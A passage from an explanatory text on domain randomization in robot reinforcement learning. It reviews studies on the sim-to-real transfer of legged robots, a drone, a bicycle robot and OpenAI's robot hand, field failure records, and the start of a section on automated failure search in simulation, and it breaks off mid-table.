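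The policies walked, trotted (moving diagonal legs together) and paced (moving the legs on one side together) on the real robot without further training. An earlier project with the same robot model needed an extra adaptation step on the real robot. Xie and colleagues traced the difference to two design choices.

One was feedback about the body's velocity, which their robot estimated from its motion sensors, joint sensors and foot contacts. The other was joint stiffness, which depends on the motor controller's gain. Xie and colleagues used a gain of 40 newton-meters per radian, against 220 in the earlier project. Softer joints reduce the force errors that bad timing causes. If a foot lands late and a joint is 0.1 radians from where the policy expected it, the torque is off by 4 newton-meters at a gain of 40 and by 22 at a gain of 220.

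To test these choices, Xie and colleagues removed the velocity feedback from the pacing policy and raised the trotting policy's gain to 160. They trained each altered design with and without randomization. Randomized training varied mass by 20 percent, inertia by 50 percent, the gain by 20 newton-meters per radian, and delay from 0 to 20 milliseconds. They left pushes and slopes out of training to see whether robustness would carry over to them. The table gives the largest disturbance at which a simulated robot stayed balanced for more than ten seconds, averaged over three policies per row.

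| Policy | Added mass | Delay | Sideways push | Uphill slope | Downhill slope | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace, original design | 20 kg | 17 ms | 43 N | 13° | 11° | succeeded |
| Pace, no velocity feedback | 18 kg | 12 ms | 22 N | 4° | 7° | failed |
| The same, randomized | 9 kg | 38 ms | 13 N | 4° | 9° | failed |
| Trot, original design | 9 kg | 17 ms | 50 N | 11° | 6° | succeeded |
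| Trot, stiff joints | 18 kg | 17 ms | 18 N | 10° | 5° | failed |
| The same, randomized | 8 kg | 41 ms | 12 N | 12° | 1° | failed |

Randomization more than doubled the delay that the robots tolerated, but the real robot's delay was under 4 milliseconds. Tolerance for added mass fell by about half, although training had varied mass. The robots also became worse at withstanding pushes, which training had not included. The trotting results are noisy (the push figure of 12 N has a standard deviation of 8 N), so the drop there may be due to chance. The effect on slopes was mixed. None of the altered designs transferred to the real robot, with or without randomization. The pacing robot without velocity feedback fell sideways because it could not control its sideways speed, and training it with sideways pushes did not help. Xie and colleagues concluded that randomization was "neither necessary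 nor sufficient" in their setting.

They also added the randomization to the original trotting design, which had already worked without it. Its top speed fell 18 percent, from 1.1 to 0.9 m/s, both in simulation and on the real robot. However, the published robustness tests cover randomization only in the two altered designs. The lost speed and the poor gains in robustness therefore come from different policies, and the slower trot may have resisted pushes better.

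Randomization helped when it addressed a real weakness. Under policies trained without it, the robot fell when the delay exceeded 17 milliseconds. A policy trained with only the delay randomized, up to 20 milliseconds, tolerated a delay of 32 milliseconds in simulation and on the real robot. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend randomizing only the parameters that simulated tests show to be a problem. That is good advice for known factors, but such tests cannot reveal a factor that the simulator lacks. Following it also gives up any accidental protection that randomizing the other parameters provides.

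The evidence comes from one robot and fairly gentle gaits, and staying balanced counted as success even if the robot ignored the commanded speed. Xie and colleagues tested one policy per gait on the real robot. There, the original pacing policy carried 8 kg and climbed a 4-degree slope, compared with 20 kg and 13 degrees in simulation, so unmodeled effects did reduce its margin. They expect a larger reality gap in running and jumping.

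### Widening only while the policy succeeds

Instead of choosing a width in advance, a program can widen the ranges until the policy starts to fail. DORAEMON, a method from Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, does this without recordings of the real robot, unlike the DROPO method. It solves

$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathcal{H}(\nu_\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal{G}(\theta,\phi)\ge\alpha.$$

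Here $\nu_\phi$ is the distribution from which the program draws simulator parameters, and $\mathcal{H}$ is its entropy, a measure of spread. For a uniform range, entropy is the logarithm of the width, so doubling a range adds the same amount of entropy whatever its starting width. $\mathcal{G}$ is the share of simulated episodes in which the policy with weights $\theta$ succeeds, and $\alpha$ is the minimum success rate allowed.

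The program alternates between training the policy and widening the distribution as far as it can while keeping a minimum success rate. It limits how much the distribution can change at each step. To predict success under a wider distribution, it reuses the latest training episodes and gives more weight to those whose parameters would become more common. If success falls below the minimum, it adjusts the distribution to recover.

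Tiboni and colleagues illustrate the floor with a cart that must stay still on a frictionless slope. If the motor can push with at most half the cart's weight, no policy can hold it on a slope steeper than 30 degrees. With a perfect policy and slopes drawn uniformly, a floor of 0.9 would let the range widen to about 33 degrees either way. A floor of 0.5 would let it widen to 60 degrees, and half of the training would then be on slopes where no policy can hold the cart. In their version of the task, policies learned every feasible slope at each floor they tried.

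Tiboni and colleagues also tried floors of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 on harder tasks, using a simulated hopper, a two-legged walker and a half-cheetah, and tested the policies across the full set of conditions. A floor of 0.9 kept the training distribution narrower than a floor of 0.5, and the resulting policies generalized worse. The researchers think these policies overfitted to the conditions they were trained on. Training that stops widening at the first difficult conditions also gives the policy no chance to learn them. But a low floor is risky too. In the walking and swimming tasks, performance declined late in training, probably because the policy was practicing on very hard or infeasible robots, so the researchers kept the best policy from earlier in the run.

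The definition of success also determines how much performance the designer gives up. In most of the simulated tasks, an episode succeeded if its return exceeded roughly 80 percent of what a policy trained without randomization earned on the nominal robot. When the researchers varied this threshold for the hopper, the method widened the ranges until performance had dropped as far as each threshold allowed.

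The main real-world test was pushing a box to a target with a seven-jointed arm. The box's center of mass was unknown, and a push that isn't in line with it makes the box turn. The simulator varied 17 parameters, including the center of mass, the box's mass, surface friction, and the damping and friction of every joint. A push succeeded if the box ended within 3 cm of the target. The table compares DORAEMON with training on the full ranges from the start and with two other ways of adjusting the distribution, AutoDR and LSDR. AutoDR widens a range when the policy succeeds at its edge, as OpenAI did for its robot hand. LSDR moves the training distribution toward a reference range.

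| Training method | Success in simulation, full ranges | Success on the real arm | Average final distance, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 15% | 4 of 30 | 8.1 cm |
| Full ranges from the start | 0.02% | 0 of 30 | 23.3 cm |
| LSDR | 38% | 14 of 30 | 7.4 cm |
| AutoDR | 30% | 8 of 30 | 4.2 cm |
| DORAEMON | 67% | 18 of 30 | 2.7 cm |

All ten policies trained on the full ranges from the start failed to learn anything useful and did worse than no randomization. DORAEMON produced a policy that succeeded in two thirds of simulated pushes over the same ranges, so the failure was in learning, not in the compromise needed to cover them. The simulated benchmark tasks support this, since gradual widening beat a fixed wide distribution even when the widening ended at that same distribution.

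With 30 trials each, the lead over LSDR on the real arm (18 successes against 14) could easily be chance, but the lead over no randomization is clear. The test does not show how much of the gain came from handling the randomized factors, such as the center of mass, and how much came from robustness to effects the simulator lacked.

### A balancing drone and a racing bicycle

Narrow ranges can help a great deal with little loss in performance. *GzDRL* (Haridevan, Kang and Shan, 2026) presents software for training policies in Gazebo, a widely used robot simulator. In one experiment, a simulated drone balanced an inverted pendulum. One policy trained with fixed physics. For the other, the program redrew the mass, inertia and motor response times every ten episodes, scaling each independently by up to 10 percent either way.

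During training, the randomized policy earned an average reward of 398, compared with 428 for the fixed one. Over 1,000 test episodes with randomized physics, it earned 643, 46 percent more than the fixed policy's 440. The training gap suggests that randomization lowers reward by about 7 percent, but that figure is uncertain because training rewards include the exploration and mistakes of a policy that is still learning, and the comparison does not test both finished policies on the nominal drone. Chance alone could also explain the gap. When Haridevan and colleagues trained a different task, hovering, from five random starting points, the final scores had a standard deviation of 7 percent.

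The benefit is large, but it applies to the factors that training varied, within the ranges it used. Haridevan and colleagues also flew a real drone, but with a different policy that followed a moving reference position, so that flight does not show whether the randomized pendulum policy would have coped better with a real drone's unmodeled air currents or vibrations.

Jenelten and colleagues had a harder machine to control, a bicycle robot that falls over if it stops balancing. It averaged 3.26 m/s on a mountain bike trail in Zurich, over six selected runs that together covered the whole trail. Training varied friction, mass (by 10 percent), the center of mass (by 3 cm) and joint friction, and added random pushes. The team varied far fewer parameters than an earlier project with the same robot but used wider ranges for those it kept, which made tuning easier. Randomizing the motor gains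 did not clearly improve real-world success.

The team also trained a policy without randomization or sensor noise and compared the two in simulation, on 4,000 robots at each of five difficulty levels. Average speeds were similar, at about 2.7 m/s with randomization and 2.6 without. On the hardest trails, 78 percent of robots survived with the randomized policy and 88 percent with the other. On the real bicycle, however, the policy trained without randomization vibrated strongly and fell immediately.

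Each policy was trained only once, so the small differences in simulation mean little. The fall on the real robot is much stronger evidence. But the team removed all the physical variation and the sensor noise together, so it is unclear which of them prevented the vibrations. The policy for Xie and colleagues' four-legged robot transferred without varied physics, but the bicycle's did not, which suggests that a robot's stability and joint control affect how much randomization it needs.

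Wider ranges did not clearly improve the finished system. The team slightly widened its ranges before the last day of trail testing, but the distance the robot covered before falling did not differ significantly from the distance on earlier days. The team also changed other parts of the system between test days. Of the 67 runs it analyzed, 20 ended when a wheel slipped on dry gravel, even though the team had varied friction in training and chosen cautious ranges for it.

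Jenelten and colleagues list "Generalization costs speed" among their lessons, but attribute it to the variety of trails in training, not to varied physics. A policy trained on a digital copy of one section of the trail averaged 5.57 m/s there in simulation, and 9.8 m/s after further tuning for speed. The general policy averaged 3.26 m/s on the real trail, so the gap reflects both specialization and the difference between simulation and reality. The team did not expect the fastest policy to work on the real trail.

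### Whether memory removes the compromise

The usual defense of wide ranges is that they only make policies without memory conservative. The warehouse robot has to walk at 1.4 m/s everywhere only if it cannot tell a dry floor from a wet one. If it remembers how its feet gripped during the last few steps, it can walk at 3.3 m/s on the dry floor and slow down on the ramp. The policies of Xie and colleagues had no memory, and the bicycle policy remembered only its last action, so their results may overstate how much variation reduces the performance of a policy that can adapt.

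Good evidence supports this reply. The theorem by Chen and colleagues requires a policy with memory, and the best policies on Peng and colleagues' real arm had memory. DORAEMON's box-pushing policy, which also used past states and actions, shows the adaptation directly. The gripper touched the box lightly, the contact revealed that the center of mass was off to one side, and the gripper moved across before continuing to push.

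Memory can reduce the compromise, but it can also make learning harder. Tiboni and colleagues added memory to a related training method and found that it sometimes made training worse. It became particularly effective only when they also gave the true simulator parameters to the critic, a second network that estimates future reward during training and is not used on the real robot. This change made the learning problem easier.

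Identifying the parameters perfectly would not solve everything either. In the same comparison, policies that received the true parameters directly sometimes generalized poorly to values outside the training distribution, probably because they had overfitted to the values they were trained on.

The more basic limit concerns what memory can identify. Bayes' rule describes the best inference possible from a history $h$ of states and actions:

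$$p(\xi\mid h)\;\propto\;p(\xi)\prod_t P_\xi(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The left side is the probability of simulator parameters $\xi$ given the history. On the right, $p(\xi)$ is their probability in training, and $P_\xi$ is the chance of each observed movement under those parameters. If $p(\xi)$ is zero, the left side is zero whatever the history. A policy with ideal memory will therefore treat an unmodeled effect as if it came from the training simulator that most resembles it.

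Suppose a strip of tape on the real table drags on the left side of the box. The box turns as if its center of mass were on the left, so the policy moves the gripper left. That is a sensible response while the box is on the tape. Once the box has passed the tape, the push is off-center, and the policy has to correct its estimate of the center of mass. If the center of mass stayed fixed within every training episode, the policy was never trained to make that correction.

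Identification also requires evidence early enough to act on. If the first evidence of slippery ground is a slide, a bicycle may be unable to recover. In the trail tests, 14 of the 67 analyzed runs ended in collisions with roots, thin trunks and other narrow obstacles that the robot's terrain map was too coarse to show. Remembering past maps wouldn't help with obstacles that were missing from all of them.

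Memory also depends on variation, because a policy trained on identical robots has no differences to learn to recognize. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this when discussing walking robots that use memory to cross rough ground without cameras. Those robots need randomization, although mainly of the ground rather than of their own bodies. Wide ranges reduce an adaptive policy's performance less, which is a reason to use them, but the designer must still choose what varies.

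### How much protection the lost speed buys

To choose how widely to randomize, a designer needs to know how much speed or precision the policy loses under normal conditions and how much better it handles effects that training left out. Of the experiments in this section, only those of Xie and colleagues tested disturbances deliberately excluded from training, and the randomized policies did no better overall. Cha and colleagues tested domain randomization on added springs and soft ground, but at only one width, so neither study shows how much protection a designer gains for a given loss of performance.

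In the missing experiment, a team would train the same robot at five or six widths, with and without memory, until each policy stopped improving. The team would then measure each policy's speed on the nominal robot and its falls on soft ground, with flexible joints, or with some other effect that no training run had included. *Physical AI* recommends reporting results for groups of conditions as well as the average, which matters here because a better average could hide more falls under one effect.

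The Laikago could trot a 660-meter patrol in 10 minutes at 1.1 m/s, but would take about 12.2 minutes at 0.9 m/s. If a fall takes up an hour of someone's time, the slower policy is worthwhile only if it prevents more than one fall in every 27 patrols. No one has yet measured how many falls caused by unmodeled factors it would prevent.

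## Tests on real robots under conditions never simulated

Researchers have also tested policies trained in varied simulators on real robots, under conditions the simulators could not produce, such as mud and rubber gloves. Unlike tests in a second physics engine, these do not depend on a simulator's simplifications. They are the best evidence that a policy can cope with unmodeled factors, although the researchers chose the conditions and usually ran far fewer trials than a simulator allows. The most striking results come from a robot hand at OpenAI and a four-legged robot at ETH Zurich.

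### A robot hand and its widening ranges

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained policies for the Shadow Dexterous Hand, which has five fingers and 20 motor-driven joints. In the easier of two tasks, the hand had to turn a block to one random orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, took too long over one orientation, or reached 50 orientations, and the score was the number reached.

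In an earlier project, the team had spent months tuning the training ranges by hand. Automatic domain randomization leaves this to a program. Training starts in a single simulator with values measured on the real hand, so every range has zero width. Each parameter then gets its own lower and upper limit, and the program adjusts the limits as follows:

1. It picks one parameter and one of its two limits at random, and sets the parameter exactly to that limit. It draws all the other parameters from their current ranges.
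2. It runs the policy in the resulting simulator and counts the successes.
3. Once it has 240 results for a limit, it averages them. If the average is 20 successes or more, the limit moves outward by a small step. If it is 10 or fewer, the limit moves back inward.

For sliding friction, each step changes a limit of the range by about 2 percent. The program tests limits in half of its runs and draws every parameter from its range in the other half. By the end of training, simulated gravity varied from 6 to 14 m/s², although the real hand would only operate at 9.8 m/s².

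The team ran each finished policy ten times on the real hand and 500 times in simulation, drawing the simulation parameters from the old hand-tuned ranges. The table's width column compares the typical (geometric mean) range width with that of the hand-tuned policy, for which the team could compute only an upper bound.

| Training ranges | Training time | Relative width | Average successes, simulated | Average successes, real hand |
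|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned | 13.8 days | 1.0 | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, early in the run | 0.6 days | 0.6 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, later in the same run | 4.4 days | 1.2 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, end of the same run | 13.8 days | 1.6 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, longer run | longer, more computers | 1.9 | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatic, widest run | longer, more computers | 2.1 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

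Policies trained with broader randomization succeeded more often on the real hand. Scores in simulation barely predicted this. The hand-tuned policy and the one trained with the widest randomization differed by only 10 percent in simulation but by a factor of 12 on the real hand.

However, training time and computing power also change down the table, along with breadth. The first three automatic policies are snapshots of one training run, so the later ones had trained for longer, and the last two policies in the table had more computing power as well. The fairest comparison is between the hand-tuned policy and the automatic one at 13.8 days, which had the same network, training time and computers. The automatic policy scored 13.3 and the hand-tuned one 2.7, though this compares only one policy of each kind. Of the ten trials behind the average of 32.0, four reached the maximum of 50 and another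 four ended at 13 or fewer.

The harder task was solving a Rubik's cube. An ordinary solver program worked out the moves, and the policy had to carry them out by turning the top face or flipping the whole cube. Undoing a full scramble took 26 turns and 17 flips. The team modeled the cube as 26 pieces and varied its friction and stiffness rather than trying to match those of a real cube.

The best policy completed a full scramble in two of ten trials and got at least halfway in six. Two of those six stopped exactly halfway, and one stopped one move short of the end, so slightly different luck would have noticeably changed the percentages. These trials used a cube with built-in sensors that measured the angles of its faces. With cameras alone, the policy got halfway in two trials and never finished. It had trained for months on about 13,000 years of simulated experience while engineers kept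 improving the simulator, so its success cannot be credited to wide randomization ranges alone.

### An old policy on a changed hand

A less noticed result from the same trials suggests the opposite. For comparison, the team reran the block-turning policy from its 2018 project, which had averaged 18.8 successes over ten trials. On the new setup, the unchanged policy averaged 4.0, and its best trial fell from 50 successes to 17. Ten trials give only a rough average, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

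Akkaya and colleagues blame changes in both the physical setup and the simulator. The policy does not use the simulator when it controls the real hand, so the more likely cause is the hand or the equipment around it. Since 2018, the team had built a larger cage for the cameras and sensors, extended the rubber on the fingertips, enlarged a pulley in the wrist, upgraded the devices that keep the tendons tight, and set the motors' torque limits as low as the hand could work with. They did not test these changes separately.

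The engineers made these changes to improve the hand's grip and keep it from breaking, not to test the policy. The rerun is therefore closer to an unknown unknown than any test in which a researcher decides what to do to the robot. It also suggests that the policy's first success depended partly on months of tuning the simulator and ranges to one hand. A new policy trained with the old ranges in the updated simulator did no better, at 2.7. The team argues that widening the ranges automatically makes such tuning unnecessary, which is plausible, but the team did not run its widest policy before and after a rebuild.

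Correcting the simulator's structure also helped. In the old simulator, the two end joints of each finger always bent by about the same amount, but on the real hand the joint nearer the palm bends first. The engineers added a simulated tendon and pulleys to match this and fitted other joint parameters to recordings. On a simplified cube with two moving faces, the average number of turns rose from 4.8 to 14.3 over ten trials each. The test doesn't separate the effect of the tendon from that of the fitted parameters, but the missing mechanics had probably reduced the number of turns considerably.

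### Gloves, straps and a frozen joint

Akkaya and colleagues also tested their best cube policy under disturbances that training had not included. They put a rubber glove on the hand, strapped several fingers together, covered the hand and cube with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. The hand still managed several turns and flips under each disturbance. The team shows the results in a video and states that it did not quantify them, so the paper gives no drop rate.

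How unfamiliar these conditions were varies. A glove changes friction and the shape of the fingers, and training had varied both. Pokes resemble disturbances that the team had added to training to stand in for effects the simulator lacked. In each episode, a random neural network, like those that Cha and colleagues later used for their humanoid, interfered with the hand. The simulated hand carried out the action

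$$a = (1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{policy}} + \alpha\,a_{\text{network}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much the interfering network contributes. The network also applied forces and torques to the pieces of the cube. In OpenAI's simulated tests, random networks worked better than networks trained to be as disruptive as possible, which the team attributed to their greater diversity. The blanket has no such counterpart among the listed variations, which changed lights, colors and cameras but put nothing between the cameras and the cube.

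The team studied damage only in simulation, where it could run 10,000 trials. The hand had to flip the cube 50 times. The first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average, and later ones settled at about 4 seconds. When the team froze a randomly chosen joint after the tenth flip, the chance of failure jumped and then gradually fell, so the policy partly adapted to damage it had not trained for. Its performance never quite matched that of hands whose joint had been frozen from the start, which in turn never matched that of an undamaged hand. The team suggests that the policy may have become too fixed on its initial estimate of how the hand behaves, or may not have had enough time to revise it.

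### Rigid ground in training, mud and snow outside

Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, tested ANYmal in environments that their simulator could not represent. The simulator contained only rigid ground, shaped into hills, random steps and stairs. Training varied friction, sensor noise and external forces on the body. The controller relied on joint sensors, motion sensors and an estimate of the body's speed, without cameras.

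The same controller, without retuning, then walked through mud, snow, thick vegetation, loose rubble and running water. In a forest, the learned controller averaged 0.45 m/s on moss and 0.34 m/s in mud, while an advanced conventional controller averaged 0.20 m/s on both. The learned controller averaged 0.25 m/s in vegetation, where the conventional one often fell. Lee and colleagues report that their controller never failed in these forest experiments, but they do not give the number of runs.

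In indoor tests, the robot carried a 10 kg load that had never been simulated, equal to 22.7 percent of its weight. It still climbed steps up to 13.4 cm high, with ten trials at each height. The conventional controller could not cross any step with the load.

Their controller also ran two robots in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition in which robots search underground spaces and nobody may touch them during a run. It completed four 60-minute missions without a failure, and the terrain included a staircase with a slope of about 45 degrees. This was impressive for 2020, but four missions are too few to establish a low failure rate. If every mission had the same independent chance of failure, this result would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate of up to 53 percent per mission.

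Lee and colleagues do not credit domain randomization with the result. They used it together with an accurate learned model of the motors, and found the two "not sufficient to achieve robust locomotion on rough terrain." They added three things:

- The policy had a memory of the last two seconds of sensor readings instead of reacting only to the present.
- Training had two stages. A "teacher" policy first learned with access to facts that only the simulator knows, such as the shape of the ground, the friction and the forces on the body. A "student" policy then learned to imitate the teacher from sensor readings alone.
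- A program chose the training terrain to match the policy's skill. It favored ground on which the policy made good progress between 50 and 90 percent of the time.

They tested each addition by removing it and retraining, with five training runs per version. Without the teacher, a student with a shorter memory failed to learn to walk on slopes or climb a step. Without the terrain program, the teacher's success rates dropped considerably. But they ran all of these comparisons in simulation on rigid ground and never tested the weaker versions in the mud, so it is unclear which additions the robot needed there. The comparison with the conventional controller does not show this either, because the two controllers differ in almost everything.

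In its discussion, the paper concludes more broadly that simulating the variety of the physical world may not be necessary. The field runs do show that training on rigid ground can prepare a robot for soft ground in at least some cases.

### Why the robots coped

One explanation, favored by Akkaya and colleagues, is that the policy uses its memory to adapt. They tested this by erasing the memory in the middle of a simulated trial. The next flips took longer, and then the hand sped up again. They also trained a separate small network to predict the simulator's settings from the policy's memory. After a few seconds, this network could tell whether the cube was larger or smaller than average more than 80 percent of the time. For the cube's mass, it was right only 50 to 60 percent of the time, which is close to chance. The policy's memory apparently held mainly information that helped it turn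 the cube.

A longer memory also helped ANYmal. In simulation, when a sideways force of 50 newtons pushed the robot for five seconds, it strayed 35.5 percent less from its path with two seconds of memory than with 0.02 seconds. Memory made a large difference on steps but little on smooth slopes. More than a second after a front foot struck a step, the policy's choice of foot height still depended on readings from the moment of impact.

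ANYmal had never trained on mud, so Bayes' rule implies that even an ideal memory could only match mud to the rigid ground that most resembles it.

Ordinary feedback is a simpler explanation. Both policies measure the body's state many times a second and correct errors. If a foot sinks 3 cm into mud, the policy can compensate in its next command without identifying the cause. This fits the results of Xie and colleagues, whose Laikago robot had no memory but still withstood pushes and slopes absent from its training. Feedback fails when the correction comes too late or makes matters worse.

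An effect missing from the simulator may also resemble something that training varied. A load on the back acts much like a steady downward push, and ANYmal had trained with forces on its body. Lee and colleagues found direct evidence for this by training a decoder, a network that reconstructs the information the simulator had given the teacher from the policy's internal signals. When the real robot carried the 10 kg load, the decoder's output indicated a downward force. In dense vegetation, it indicated a force against the direction of travel, and the policy pushed through. On a wet whiteboard, it indicated lower friction from the first slip until about two seconds after the robot returned to normal ground, a delay that matches the length of the policy's memory.

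The decoder provides good but incomplete evidence. It returned a force for the load when it could have returned none, so the policy must represent a load in nearly the same way as a push. However, the decoder was trained to output simulator facts such as forces, friction and terrain, but not the robot's mass or the presence of plants, so it could not show that the policy had recognized a heavier body or a bush as such.

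The three explanations are compatible. ANYmal most likely coped with the vegetation because its memory detected a persistent drag that resembled the pushes from training, and the feedback learned for those pushes was also the right response to leaves. If so, its robustness has the same limit as that of Cha and colleagues' humanoid, and would cover most mud but not a snare.

### An experiment that would separate them

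Nobody has run the test that would show how much each explanation contributes. It would compare four versions of one walking policy, with long or short memory and trained with or without random forces. Each version would control a real robot walking over firm steps, over the same steps with a load on its back, through mud, and through loops of cord that tighten when the robot presses forward.

If robustness comes mainly from feedback, all four versions should perform about as well as each other with the load and in the mud. If it comes mainly from memory, the versions with long memory should do better and should improve during their first seconds in the mud. If it depends mainly on how closely the test conditions resemble the training conditions, the versions trained without forces should do much worse with the load and somewhat worse in the mud. Every version should do badly in the cord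 test, unless memory helps the robot detect that continuing to push forward is useless.

The firm steps are needed as a baseline because changing the training can alter a policy's general competence, as it did in Jin and colleagues' robot-arm trials. The random forces would also have to be the only difference in training, which is difficult because removing them might lead the policy to learn a different gait.

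The experiment would need about 62 trials per version and condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in success from 90 to 70 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. Four versions and four conditions would take 992 trials, not counting repeats of the training to rule out luck. That is a lot for a walking robot that can break when it falls. Jin and colleagues ran more than ten times as many trials with robot arms, so an arm version of the experiment, with loads, soft objects and snagging cables, seems feasible.

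### What a demonstration can establish

Most published tests under conditions never simulated consist of a few successes, which show that a policy can work under those conditions but are much weaker evidence of how often it does. Even the best-measured results have a large margin of error. In the OpenAI trials, the policy trained with the widest randomization averaged 32.0, with a standard error of 6.4.

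The researchers also choose the test conditions, and gloves, loads and mud are mild enough to risk expensive hardware on. An automated search for failures would test different conditions. Outdoor results also depend on where the robot is sent. ANYmal's controller followed directions from a person or a navigation program, and Lee and colleagues note that it would walk off a cliff if told to.

Publication also favors successful tests. Suppose ten teams each test their robot under one condition they never simulated, and each has a 30 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one of them gets a good video is 97 percent. Readers who see only the successful videos will think the method is much more reliable than it is.

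Published results cannot always be reproduced. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* is unusual in reporting its own failed rerun. Other failures come to light only when a competing team reruns a method for comparison. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) describes several attempts to retrain HoST, a published method for teaching a humanoid to get up after a fall, from its official code. The results differed notably from those in the original HoST paper. The 2025 paper attributes the difference to the instability of learning such skills from scratch. It presents a method that competes with HoST, but other users had noticed the same discrepancy.

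### Field trials that report their failures

Several recent studies of humanoid and four-legged robots report how often the robots failed. They mostly test whole systems, often in conditions that training covered, so they do not show what randomization contributed. They are useful for measuring how often capable robots still fail in places more difficult than a laboratory floor.

*Robust Humanoid Walking on Compliant and Uneven Terrain with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a humanoid failed three of nine trials on irregular blocks, a soft gym mattress and a foam block, even though its training had varied both the height and the softness of the ground. A version trained only on rigid uneven ground twisted its ankles dangerously even on a flat floor, in its only trial. The four-legged ANYmal needed no simulated mud, but soft surfaces remain hard for humanoids, including the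 one that fell on a gym mat in tests by Cha and colleagues, possibly because two feet leave much less margin for error than four.

*RPL* (2026) describes a Unitree G1 humanoid on a 50-meter course with a slope, staircases and stepping stones 60 cm apart. Any misstep ended the trial. The robot completed six of ten crossings, three of five with a 2 kg load and three of five without. The failures came from feet landing on the edges of stones, from the side edge of the staircase, and from the load swinging. With ten trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 88 percent.

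*Hiking in the Wild* (2026) also counts every fall before the end of a route as a failure, and shows a robot slipping off the edge of a stair. Its humanoid walked over stairs and flat ground for four minutes without falling. Both papers trace falls to the edges of stairs or stones, where a few centimeters of error matter. Edges are a known hazard in training robots on stairs, so some of the remaining failures come from imprecision and have little to do with missing physics.

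A recovery rate also depends on which trials it counts. *ReLoco* (2026) tested a humanoid, Tiangong 3.0, with one policy for walking, running and getting up. In 47 disturbance trials, the robot stayed up in 5 and fell in 34 while the policy remained in control, getting up by itself each time. In the other 8, the hardware's protection system cut in immediately. The robot therefore recovered from 100 percent of the falls that the policy could respond to, but it ended up on its feet without help in only 39 of the 47 trials, or 83 percent. The paper gives the counts needed to calculate both figures. The robot also walked outdoors for about ten minutes in total without a fall, which would be consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate of up to 18 falls an hour.

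The most useful record of failures is in *ForEnt* (2026), for which Kirdwichai and Tarapore steered a Unitree Go2, a small four-legged robot with a learned trotting gait, through eight woodland sites in Southampton, UK. The robot got stuck for more than three seconds 69 times in 1.7 km, or about once every 25 meters. It tripped over logs and other hard obstacles, caught its legs in vines, sank into soft ground, or ended up with its body resting on a log and its feet off the ground. Trips and entanglements were the most common.

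Kirdwichai and Tarapore set out to record failures and picked ground where they would be frequent, so these numbers do not give the failure rate of an average walk in the woods. Even so, one 227-meter stretch had no failures, while another of 200 meters had 12. Unusually, *ForEnt* also includes the runs that ended with a motor shutdown or a damaged sensor mount. The paper lists ten earlier collections of field recordings, and none of the seven from legged robots marks where the robot failed, because the researchers had planned those runs to go smoothly.

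*Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025) is more favorable to legged robots in forests. Over five field campaigns, ANYmal robots coped with branches, mud and undergrowth while measuring trees, and the paper concludes that the hardware is mature, though longer legs and a different foot would help. ANYmal weighs about 44 kg, while the Go2 belongs to a class of 10 to 20 kg robots with less ground clearance. The two studies also had different aims, one to complete a survey and the other to find problems, so they don't contradict each other.

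The vines are the most relevant to the three explanations because they can hold a robot in place, like the packing strap tied to a loaded rack. Pushing through, as ANYmal did, only helps if the plants give way. In one of the Go2's entanglements, the operator kept commanding the robot forward for about three seconds, as the test protocol required, and then had to back it out. The failure was not entirely due to the walking policy, which was following the operator's commands.

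## Automated search for failures in simulation

Random testing is a poor way to find rare but serious failures. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied five simulated humanoids that had learned to stand without falling. The one with the median failure rate fell about once in 110,000 random trials, so 10,000 such trials would have had a 91 percent chance of producing no falls.

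An automated search spends its trials on the situations that seem most likely to cause failures. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, divide the work into three tasks. Falsification looks for any disturbance that makes the system break its specification, most-likely failure analysis looks for the most probable such disturbance, and failure probability estimation works out how often failures occur. The methods treat the controller as a black box, only running it and observing the result, so they work on neural networks too large to analyze mathematically.

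### From a specification to a failure

Suppose the warehouse robot walks down an aisle toward a shelf post on its right, and two people bump into it on the way. The bumps push it sideways by $x_1$ and $x_2$ centimeters, with positive numbers meaning to the right. Each is random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10 cm. The robot corrects half of the first displacement before the second bump, so when it reaches the post it is

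$$d = 0.5\,x_1 + x_2$$

centimeters from the middle of the aisle. It hits the post if $d$ is 40 or more. This happens about once in 5,800 walks, and 1,000 random simulations would miss it 84 percent of the time.

The search begins with a specification, in this case "at the post, $d$ is below 40". Engineers often write specifications in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. An example from Corso and colleagues requires that two aircraft never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time.

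The specification then becomes a score, called its robustness, that measures how close a run came to violating it. Here the robustness is $40 - d$. A run with a score of 35 passed easily, a run with a score of 2 nearly hit the post, and a negative score means a collision. Without the score, a passing run would give an optimizer no information.

Next, the optimizer proposes disturbances, runs the simulator and looks for changes that lower the score. It might start with bumps of 5 and −3 cm (a score of 40.5), move on to 30 and 10 cm (a score of 15), and arrive at 60 and 40 cm (a score of −30). Corso and colleagues describe many optimizers. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a higher score to escape a local minimum, and Bayesian optimization builds a fast statistical model of the score to choose the next run. In reinforcement learning, an adversary learns to choose each disturbance from the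 simulation's current state.

The search found a failure, but bumps of 60 and 40 cm are too improbable to justify redesigning a robot. Adaptive stress testing therefore rewards the adversary for choosing likely disturbances. At every step, the adversary receives the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose, and it receives a large penalty at the end if the system did not fail. In the example, the logarithm is $-x^2/200$ for each bump, omitting a constant.

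| First bump | Second bump | Position at the post | Result | Sum of the logarithms |
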